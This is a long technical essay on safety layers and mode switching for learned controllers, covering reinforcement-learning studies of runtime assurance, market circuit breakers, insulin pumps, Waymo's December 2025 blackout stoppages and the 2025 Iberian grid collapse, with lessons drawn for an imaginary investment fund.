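Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to find out whether agents come to depend on runtime assurance, their term for a safety layer that replaces unsafe actions. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and ten random seeds for each set-up. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with a speed limit that fell as the craft approached. They tested each trained agent 100 times with the layer on and again with it off.

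The table gives PPO's success rate in two-dimensional docking with two kinds of Simplex layer. The explicit layer uses a boundary computed beforehand, while the implicit layer simulates the fallback's path at every step.

| Training | Implicit, on | Implicit, off | Explicit, on | Explicit, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| No layer, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 67% | 68% |
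| Layer, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 85% | 83% |
| Layer, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 88% | 89% |
| Layer, executed action credited | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" learn to depend on the layer, partly depending on the random seed. Their clearest example is the fall from 92 to 34%, but agents that had never trained with a layer fell almost as far, from 73 to 27%, so a fall alone does not show that training with the layer caused the dependence. With the layer off, the penalty made more difference. Agents trained without a layer succeeded 93% of the time if they had been penalized for violations and 27% if they had not. Chance also matters, since the success rates of four batches of agents trained with neither layer nor penalty ranged from 20 to 47% with the layer off.

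Checking only whether the craft docked can also miss dangerous behaviour. Agents trained with the explicit layer and no penalty docked almost as often without it, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with a penalty broke one on about 1 step in 565, although the two groups docked about equally often.

Training PPO on the executed actions failed badly. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the layer's corrections kept the agents from exploring. Another difficulty, described in *SafeExplorer* (2026), is that the training data come from two policies when a recovery controller takes over for several steps. The usual statistical correction for such data is undefined if the recovery controller always gives the same action in the same state. SAC, which can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, balanced the pendulum well after training on executed actions.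 It seldom docked the spacecraft under any set-up, so the docking results are weak evidence either way.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, but it used a different safety filter and a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Over 1,000 test courses, a policy trained with only the filter succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A policy trained with neither filter nor penalty succeeded 51.4% of the time without the filter, so here training with the filter alone seems to have made the policy less successful when the filter was off. The results do not include the variation between seeds.

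Adding a penalty during training raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7%. Training with the penalty alone achieved 91.9%, so the penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement in this test. The filter mainly helped by preventing collisions during training. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, and it avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs with no filter running.

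In a third experiment, *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) trained agents with and without a safety layer. They ended with similar success, but the agent with the layer used more fuel and torque. The experiment could not have detected whether an agent depended on the layer, because the tests during training always kept the layer on for agents trained with it and off for agents trained without it.

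### A policy that needs no intervention

Some learned policies stop triggering their safety layer altogether. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. If a prediction shows the system leaving its safe range, the safety layer substitutes a standard controller and the shortest wait. Each override deducts 100 points from the policy's reward, and the policy also receives a signal that the layer intervened on the previous step.

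Policies trained with SAC needed no interventions from the safety layer on a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart or a simplified drone, at any of 11 reward settings. On a more realistic drone, one policy needed none while waiting an average of 94% of the maximum time between actions. These results come from single training runs. PPO failed on the pendulum, where it either acted as often as possible or kept triggering the safety layer. Hamilton's group had found PPO better suited to a safety layer, so neither result supports a general rule about which algorithm to use.

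A policy that needs no intervention in familiar conditions may still need the layer under stress. When Haroon and colleagues changed the mass of the simulated systems by up to 30% or added disturbances, the layer had to handle what the policy could not. Similarly, if the fund's controller never reached a cap in five calm years, its owner would have learned little about how it would behave in the next crash.

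### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, the complex controller stays off after a switch until someone re-enables it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added rules for retraining a neural controller and giving it back control:

1. While the fallback is in control, the neural controller continues to make proposals, but the system only simulates their effect one step ahead.
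2. A training program updates the network from these simulated results, with a large penalty for each proposal that would lead to an unrecoverable state.
3. The neural controller regains control when a stricter condition holds than the one that removed it.

In one of their simulations, a rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second drives among obstacles. When the rover is at full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The neural controller returns only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which is a form of hysteresis. For an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes, the system simulates the retrained controller for ten steps and returns control to it if no new switch would occur.

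The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. When Phan and colleagues then tested the neural controller on its own from 1,000 starting points, retraining had cut the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations that had come up in the rover's runs.

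The pancreas controller went from failing in all 1,000 tests to failing in none. However, Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained it, so it was easy to improve. They also report only 61 updates, although at least 250 runs triggered retraining, so it is unclear how much retraining the result required.

They also compared two ways of learning from an unsafe proposal on a simulated pendulum. Policies trained on the fallback's replacement actions made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 tests, while policies trained on their own proposals, with a penalty for the unsafe ones, made none. The result was the same for two learning algorithms. As in the two-action example, a controller that never receives a bad score for an unsafe action gets no training signal to stop proposing it.

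### Whether to freeze learning in crisis mode

Neural Simplex updates the network only while the fallback is in control, which is when conditions are worst. The argument for this is that a controller that isn't retrained returns with the fault that caused the switch and may soon cause another. Crises also provide data that ordinary training lacks. Retraining can be fast enough, at least for small systems. In *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, it finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the condition for returning control was met, less than a tenth of a control period.

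The argument for freezing a controller's weights during a crisis is that retraining would produce a controller its owner hasn't tested. Retraining can also improve some results while worsening others. After the first 20,000 updates, the rover made fewer unrecoverable proposals, but its average reward was lower than before retraining and more runs ran out of time. Freezing also makes the controller's behaviour easier to reconstruct, because the same weights produced every proposal during the crisis.

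The fund also has no simulator like the rover's. It can work out from actual prices what a small rejected purchase would have earned, but not how a very large one would have affected the market. Each crisis provides only a few weeks of data, so the controller might learn the peculiarities of that crisis.

The fund can get most of the benefit of both by freezing the working controller, training a copy on the crisis data, and releasing the copy under a new version number only after testing it on other crises. Until then, the working controller still has the old fault, so the fund should keep tighter caps if that fault caused the escalation. The case for immediate retraining is stronger for a robot with an accurate simulator and frequent, similar faults.

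### Whether to penalise interventions

Experiments by Hamilton's and Yang's groups favour a penalty if the controller may have to work without the layer. But Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a penalty is unnecessary under certain conditions. Their result concerns a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure and changes no others. If such a filter stays on during training and use, the best policy learned through it performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the limits. In their simulated driving tests, a filter that checked for a safe way to stop allowed no violations, and the filtered policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

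Later work follows the same approach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies through a filter with no extra reward terms for overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps safety out of the task reward, but notes that the theorem does not cover its own filter, which is learned and only approximately correct.

The fund's caps do not meet the conditions either. A 25% limit on stocks blocks many harmless holdings. The caps also change with the mode, but the filter must stay the same over time. The fund could largely solve this by giving the controller the current mode and the count of calm readings as inputs, but a later change to the thresholds would still invalidate the training.

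Penalties can make the controller too cautious or teach it to avoid the trigger instead of the danger. The fund should therefore penalise proposals that exceed a cap, not the escalation itself. The penalty in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* equals the distance between the proposed and the permitted action, so a slight excess brings a small penalty. Hamilton's group used fixed penalties and left the effect of their size to future work, so the fund would have to test to find a suitable size.

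### Testing with the safety layer off

The argument against testing the controller without its caps is that nobody intends to run it that way. Under the theorem of Oh and colleagues, the policy and the filter form one system, and the policy's proposals on their own don't matter. A poor test result could lead an owner to reject a controller that works well with its caps.

If the trigger misses a crisis, the fund stays in normal mode, and a controller that learned to rely on the crisis caps is then most dangerous. The fund should therefore run each new version of the controller through simulated crises with the correct caps, with normal-mode caps throughout, and with no caps at all. It should measure returns and also count the proposals that exceed the crisis caps, because a controller can succeed at its task while breaking limits, just as the spacecraft agents could dock successfully while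 breaking the speed limit most of the way. The larger the gap between the first two runs, the more the fund's safety depends on the trigger firing in time.

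## Statistics from deployed systems

Most mode schemes with a long record of use govern stock markets or conventional automation, not learned controllers. Their statistics show how triggers, thresholds and exit rules work outside a simulation. They also cover failures that can also occur in a learned controller's mode scheme, such as those caused by a stale reading or by one part of a system switching later than the rest. They can't show how a learned controller behaves inside its caps or how often it would need them.

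### How US trading halts work

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US stocks and stock options when the S&P 500 index falls too far below the previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges and the regulator FINRA with advice from large trading firms, describes the rules. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day, so an index hovering around a 7% fall can't cause chatter. However, trading resumes after 15 minutes even if the market is still under stress, whereas the imaginary fund waits for calm readings.

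The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the price bands for individual stocks (LULD stands for "limit up-limit down"). During the day, the bands lie a fixed percentage above and below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the percentage is usually 5% for large companies and 10% for others. With a 5% band, a stock with an average price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper one, the stock enters a "limit state". If nobody executes or cancels that order within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

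In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, up 29% and 22% from 2024. Only 11% of limit states turned into pauses, so the 15-second wait avoided many interruptions. Most pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. Pauses in that group rose by about a quarter, although the average volatility of smaller companies' shares hardly changed. The committee concluded that the bands needed no recalibration, but the counts alone can't establish that, because they don't show whether the extra pauses prevented bad trades or interrupted harmless ones.

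### The halts of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US stocks fell sharply as the market opened. The price bands caused 1,278 halts that day, according to a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) count reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 exchange-traded funds that had listed options. The detailed results show that trading paused at least once in 90 of them, although the covering memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number that never paused. Fifty funds paused more than four times, and one paused 11 times. Pauses could recur soon after one another because a five-minute pause ends whether or not the price has settled. The fund's rule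 of three calm readings would prevent this, but a market also needs to reopen quickly so that buyers and sellers can agree on a new price.

Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the fund pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of the day's single-stock halts came while prices were rising from their lows, too late to stop a fall. The imaginary fund's crisis mode could likewise still be on after prices have stopped falling.

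The market-wide breaker, meanwhile, never fired. SEC staff examined why in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and Hedge Fund Alpha reprints the summary in *Equity Market Volatility*. The official S&P 500 index fell by only 5.2%, while SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks it, fell by 7.8%. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened late, and the index used each stock's Friday closing price until that stock opened. By 9:35, five minutes after the market opened, only 38% of the exchange's S&P 500 stocks had opened.

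The rules worked as written, but the index reading they used was based partly on three-day-old data. A count of market-wide halts would therefore make that morning look calm. Comparing the index with SPY would have revealed the fault, just as a second volatility feed could for the fund. It is less clear that a halt would have helped. SPY had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt triggered near the low would have blocked trading during the recovery.

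### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker fired four times as Covid-19 spread in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold. The falls in the table are relative to the previous day's close.

| Date | Trading stopped | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
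| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group found that more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly, but some linked markets were slower. CME, which runs the market in S&P 500 futures, had to halt trading manually after hearing about the halts on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. Agbedo and Qu's check that every product has reached the new state is meant to catch such delays.

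The group concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market without causing harm. Quoted prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. This is good evidence that the mechanism worked, but weaker evidence that it calmed the market. Three of the halts came in the first six minutes of trading, and the SEC staff's study of 2015 found that the first 15 minutes are usually the most volatile of the day, so volatility would probably have fallen later in the morning anyway. The group was also made up of the exchanges that operate the breaker and firms that trade on them, so it had an interest in the finding.

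Exchanges arrived at the present thresholds for halting trading by trial and error. In 1988 they set them at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index (then 12% and 19%). As the index rose, these falls became smaller in percentage terms. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but that October a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading, and a fall of 7.2% closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little evidence that the market had needed a halt. In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30%. These were too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, so in 2012 the exchanges lowered them to 7, 13 and 20%.

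The fund's thresholds could become outdated in the same way. If ordinary volatility rose over several years, a reading of 0.8 would no longer indicate unusual stress, and the fund would spend much of its time in cautious mode. Measuring stress relative to recent years would avoid this, but after a long crisis the fund would treat high volatility as normal.

### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may cause some of the trading halts on record, because traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it, which pushes prices to the threshold faster. This is known as the magnet effect.

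The best-known example is from China, which introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days. Later that year, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling had intensified as Chinese markets approached a 7% fall, because traders wanted to sell before the market closed. The subcommittee recommended raising the first US threshold to about 10%. The MWCB Working Group also describes a belief that the US rules added to the selling in October 1997, because after the first halt the next threshold was close and reaching it would end trading for the day.

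"The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", by Chen and co-authors, gives these concerns some theoretical support. According to MIT Sloan, the paper models the same market with and without a breaker. The breaker generally lowers prices in the model, so the prospect of a halt can affect trading before any halt occurs.

The evidence from March 2020 on a magnet effect at the 7% threshold is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. It also quoted the NYSE's view that on three of the four days the market stabilised near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) used detailed trade and quote records and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. The WFE represents exchanges, so it has an interest in the result, but its finding is the most direct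 evidence against a magnet effect.

The MWCB Working Group also found no such effect at 7% or 13%, although its argument is weaker. It points out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that on the halt days the index fell further after reopening but never reached 13%. The further falls are weak evidence about the 7% threshold, because that halt can't happen twice in a day and traders no longer had to hurry to beat it. On 9, 12 and 16 March, S&P 500 futures had already fallen to their overnight limit of 5%, and the index reached 7% soon after the market opened. 18 March is the only halt day with a long approach to study. The index began to drop at about 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the threshold.

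A fall that speeds up near a threshold doesn't prove that the breaker sped it up, because the news may have got worse. To measure the breaker's effect, researchers would need to know how the same market would have behaved without it. Since 1962, the index has fallen 7% or more during the day on only 16 days, and only the four in March 2020 occurred under the current thresholds.

The Chinese and American findings can both be right. Reaching the threshold in China shut traders out until the next day, as did reaching the second US threshold in 1997. The current US 7% threshold stops them for only 15 minutes, so they have less reason to rush to trade before a halt. The 20% threshold would end the day's trading, but the group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about it.

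One small fund's thresholds would hardly affect the market. But if many funds had to sell stocks at the same published volatility reading, other traders could sell first and make the fall worse. Publishing the exact thresholds makes a scheme easier to predict for both investors and those traders.

### New bands for overnight trading

Nasdaq plans to add a 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. trading session for US stocks starting 6 December 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Nasdaq Moves To Nearly Round-The-Clock Trading With New 23/5 Schedule*. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands that stay fixed throughout that session. The bands are based on the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. For most stocks, the lower band is 20% below the lower of these prices and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. A stock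 that closed at $100 and traded at $110 that evening could trade between $80 and $132. Using two prices makes it less likely that a stale one will misplace the bands.

The exchange that lists a stock can halt it overnight, for example if traders keep placing orders outside the price bands, but a price that reaches a band doesn't trigger an automatic pause. The scheme therefore combines a fixed cap with manual escalation. Once halted, the stock stays halted for the rest of the night, which makes sense when few people are trading because there might be few buyers if it reopened quickly.

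In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges concede that the bands may keep some prices from fully reflecting news. They expect this to affect only a minority of stocks and think the protection against mistaken trades outweighs this drawback. They will collect data on overnight trading and then propose permanent rules, probably with bands that move with the price.

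### Insulin pumps

Hybrid closed-loop insulin pumps are deployed controllers that sometimes hand control back to a person. They use a glucose sensor to adjust the background supply of insulin automatically, while the user still requests doses for meals. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G falls back in two stages. If sensor readings stop, or the pump has delivered insulin at its upper or lower limit for too long, it can switch to a fixed rate that should be safe for a limited time. If the problem continues, it moves to manual mode, where it follows a preset schedule and the user has to make any other adjustments.

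The fixed rate gives the user time to deal with the problem, but each exit can bring alarms and extra work. Users who tire of these may stop using automatic mode. The average number of exits per user in automatic mode would then fall, because the people with the most trouble would no longer be counted. Manufacturers should therefore report how many users gave up on automatic mode as well as how often the others were forced out of it. Later pumps addressed one cause of interruptions by using sensors that don't need routine finger-prick calibration.

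### Google's data-centre cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google has cooled its data centres with a learned controller that has a fallback. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions in which it has little confidence and chooses the most efficient remaining action that meets the operators' safety limits. A separate control system at the data centre checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

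If the AI breaks a safety limit, control automatically passes to a neutral state. The transfer is gradual to avoid sudden changes, which is also the purpose of the fund's daily limit on trades. Operators can also leave AI control at any time and return to the previous, conventional cooling rules. Unlike a Simplex system, which switches before a breach, this failover responds after one. That may be acceptable if the operators set their limits well short of dangerous temperatures, so that the neutral state has time to work. Waiting for a breach would be much riskier for the fund, since no later trade can undo a loss.

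Gamble and Gao report that energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical level when autonomous control began and about 30% better nine months later. The team deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, so the benefit was considerable even under strict limits. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system switched to its fallback or how often operators took control, so the energy savings show that the learned controller was useful but not whether the fallback was effective.

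### Meta's tuning controller

Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a mode scheme for a system that classifies data so that Meta can apply the right privacy rules. A field called "age", for example, may hold a person's age or how long a computer should keep a temporary file. Fixed rules classify about 85% of items, and a language model handles the rest. The modes control only a separate process, outside live classification, that tries to improve the classifier by changing its instructions and proposing new rules.

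This process starts in a mode called Observing, in which it gathers evidence. Maintaining is normal operation. Conserving applies when improvements slow down, and Pausing, which calls for human review, applies when quality is in doubt. The process can return from both of these stricter modes when results improve. Diagnosing is for fundamental problems, such as unreliable labels or badly defined categories. Meta calls it an "absorbing state", meaning that the process can't leave it by itself. Once a systemic fault repeats, the process stops and hands the problem to a person.

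One measure of quality is Cohen's kappa, which compares the labels chosen by a panel of three AI judges with labels that people have reviewed:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two sets of labels agree on 90% of items, but chance would produce 80% agreement, kappa is 0.5. Correcting for chance matters because most data isn't sensitive, so a classifier that calls everything harmless can look accurate. If quality declines for two or more rounds, the process freezes its changes and starts an audit. Waiting for a second round does little harm because the live classifier keeps using its tested rules.

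The process also has a detector for something like chatter. It ends any run that keeps alternating between two sets of instructions without improving. Meta says this avoids thousands of wasted classifications per stalled run, but doesn't say how many runs stalled or how often each mode was used.

Such counts would help reveal faults in the classifier. In one deployment, a bug made some fixed rules fail silently, and the language model handled those items instead. The system kept producing answers, so the only visible sign was that the share of items handled by rules stopped growing even as people added more rules. Fixing the bug raised that share at once. A working fallback can hide the failure that triggered it, so the fund should track how often it uses its fallback even when returns look normal.

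### Estimating what would have happened without the switch

None of these counts includes the losses that would have occurred without a switch. On 24 August 2015, for example, trading in the fund IVV halted twice, and the gap between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its usual size in the period between the halts. The gap for SPY, which tracks the same index and never halted, was about six times its usual size. The halts may have driven traders away from IVV, or traders may have already been leaving and caused the halts. The SEC study was exploratory and did not test these explanations.

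Limit states allow a larger comparison. In 2025, about 86,000 ended without a pause and about 11,000 led to one. Researchers could compare how prices moved afterward in the two groups, but the groups differ from the start. A stock pauses because nobody traded with or withdrew the order at the band, which is a sign of trouble. A fairer test would vary the waiting time at random across similar stocks.

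When a whole market stops, nobody can observe the prices at which people would have traded. With a learned controller, however, the owner can record the proposed action beside the executed one. Meta does something similar when it runs a new rule in "shadow mode", logging the rule's answers on realistic data without acting on them. Suppose the fund's controller proposes 68% in stocks, but crisis mode has already reduced the holding to 25%. If stocks then fall by 8%, the cap has saved about 3.4% of the fund's value. If they rise by 6% after another switch, it has cost about 2.6%, a difference that a count of switches would not show.

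This estimate leaves out any effect of the fund's own trades on prices, and it becomes less reliable the longer a mode lasts. After the first day, the controller bases its proposals on a portfolio that the cap has already changed, so the fund no longer knows what the controller would have done without the cap.

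## Incident inquiries into mode switching

Investigators reconstruct a single event from surviving records, so an inquiry can explain why a switch failed on a particular day, which counts of switches rarely do. Inquiries have covered a fleet of robotaxis that stopped in the road, a blackout across Spain and Portugal, and an airliner crash. Only the robotaxis used learned controllers, but in all three cases the outcome was bad even though the main switching rules worked largely as designed.

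### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the affected area. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also ask a person to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the remote assistant advises the car but does not take control, and that the car then typically proceeds.

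Waymo's cars were driving normally before the blackout. The trigger for each car was low confidence about a dark traffic signal, and the action was to request confirmation and wait for a reply. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that the requests queued, and some cars blocked the road while they waited.

The best public figures come from a city hearing on 2 March 2026, where Supervisor Bilal Mahmood cited 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. The Voice of San Francisco reported that this number comes from data Waymo gave its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cases in which people had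 to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 robotaxis as stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops. Waymo said just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 signals would not give a failure rate, because a car could also stop in ordinary traffic.

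### Why asking for help fails for a fleet

If one car requests help, it waits a few seconds for an assistant, since other cars seldom request help at the same moment. A blackout gives every car the same reason to request it. The illustrative calculation below uses 800 cars and 70 assistants, which are close to the figures from the hearing, but its other numbers are invented. It assumes that all the cars are in the area at once and that the assistants serve no other city.

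Suppose an assistant needs one minute per request, so 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car asks once every two hours, which produces about seven requests a minute. In the blackout, each car asks after every eight minutes of driving. The fleet sends 100 requests a minute at first, and the queue grows by 30 a minute. Growth then slows, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Once the queue has settled, the average wait is:

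wait = (cars × minutes per request / assistants) − minutes of driving between requests − minutes per request

This gives 800/70 − 8 − 1, or about 2.4 minutes. At any moment, about 240 of the 800 cars are stopped, with 70 receiving help and 170 waiting for it.

The formula applies only when every assistant is busy. With 200 cars, the same blackout would produce at most 25 requests a minute and hardly any queue. With 1,600 cars and the same staff, the wait would be almost 14 minutes. A procedure that works well for a small fleet can fail suddenly as the fleet grows. This fits Waymo's account that it introduced the confirmation requests during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

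Waymo's main remedy is to tell the cars about power outages so that they cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. In the example, halving the requests would cut demand to at most 50 a minute, which 70 assistants could handle. Just keeping up with all the requests would take about 90 assistants. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, and Waymo has not published figures on how safely the cars cross junctions without them.

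The cars also needed a rule for what to do when no answer came. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one uncertain car, but at a busy junction it becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Under a time limit, a car that had waited too long could have proceeded as at a four-way stop if the junction was clear, or pulled over if it wasn't. The imaginary fund's time limit for checking a reading with a second supplier serves the same purpose.

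Waymo's stricter mode for the whole fleet was to suspend the service, park the cars and return them to depots in waves, and people decided when to use it. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the hearing that the company had not paused at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. PG&E, the utility, had also been too optimistic about when power would return. The length of the queue might have been a better trigger than a forecast, since Waymo could measure it directly.

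Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold. Firefighters and police then moved some cars themselves, a fallback that nobody had planned. Waymo has since given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency.

The hearing could not end in a penalty because the state, not the city, regulates robotaxis. In January, a judge in a state administrative hearing had reprimanded Waymo for withholding the number of stoppages as a trade secret. Mahmood contrasted the wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds the law requires. SFCTA reports that the city also expects Waymo to comply with a state law that lets emergency services direct robotaxis away from an area.

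Waymo's data were enough to count the stops, but outsiders still cannot check the queueing explanation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company was still withholding basic figures weeks after the event. At the March hearing, it declined to disclose how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote assistants it had for each car in its fleet. A record of when each car sent its request, received an answer and moved off would show how much of the delay came from the queue.

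### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Under EU law, a grid is in the normal state when its voltages and power flows are within limits and would remain so after any single fault on a prepared list, a requirement engineers call the N-1 criterion. A grid that fails this criterion but is still within its limits is in the alert state rather than the emergency state. A grid is in the blackout state when it has lost more than half of its demand or has had no voltage for at least three minutes.

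ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Its presentation of the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), does not name the system state declared in the last minutes before the blackout. The measurements suggest it was the normal state. According to Digital Substation, the grid operators' calculations had shown the system to be N-1 secure all morning. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, reports in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that voltages on the 400 kV network at 12:30 were rising but within its limits of 375 to 435 kV.

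EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) disagrees with Red Eléctrica's account of the morning as a whole. EPRI, an American research institute, found that voltages in many places had risen into the "emergency operating range". The accounts probably differ because Spain allowed up to 435 kV, while most of Europe uses a limit of 420 kV. Both come from interested parties, since two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and Red Eléctrica was defending its own operation of the grid. But a 420 kV limit would not have given a warning just before the collapse, because voltages had settled below that level by 12:32, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

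### How the voltage ran away

The collapse involved reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it pulls the voltage down. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was:

reactive power absorbed = output × √(1/k² − 1)

From 12:32, large renewable plants, whose power factor was set between 0.98 and 1, cut their output by about 500 MW. If all of them were running at 0.98, they absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power as a result, so the voltage rose.

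Earlier actions had left the grid with little protection against rising voltage. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting power lines, but both measures raised the voltage. Because the swings had also caused dips in voltage, Red Eléctrica had disconnected some of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of its reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest on manually.

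High voltage at individual plants triggered the cascade, as the plants disconnected to protect their equipment. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW of generation. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 MW in several provinces. Each loss removed more reactive power absorption and pushed the voltage higher. The last link to France tripped at 12:33:24.

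Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the required delay. Even correct settings left little margin, because plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and the grid could operate at up to 435 kV. Some plants could therefore disconnect at the grid's upper operating limit. The fund would make the same mistake if it entered crisis mode only when its losses were large enough for its lenders to force it to sell.

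The automatic defence plans then disconnected customers, as they should when frequency falls. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but the problem was high voltage. The panel concluded that the plans worked as designed and could not have stopped the collapse. EPRI thinks they may have made the overvoltage worse, since disconnecting demand also tends to raise voltage. A cautious mode is similarly mismatched to the problem when it slows a network controller that is already sending too little.

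### Why the grid states gave no warning

The states depended on the voltage level and did not account for how fast it was changing, which was an important warning sign. EPRI describes changes of more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, enough to raise the voltage from 420 to 435 kV. Even a stricter voltage limit would therefore have left too little time to switch reactors manually.

A preliminary report from Comillas, a university in Madrid, tests a measure of how quickly voltage changes:

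r = √(moving average of (dV/dt)²)

Here dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage V changes. Suppose one station alternates each minute between 405 and 406 kV, and another between 395 and 415 kV. Both stay within the European limits, but r is 1 kV per minute at the first station and 20 at the second. In the real data, the measure was already abnormal in the week before the blackout, extreme on 28 April and normal again on 5 May.

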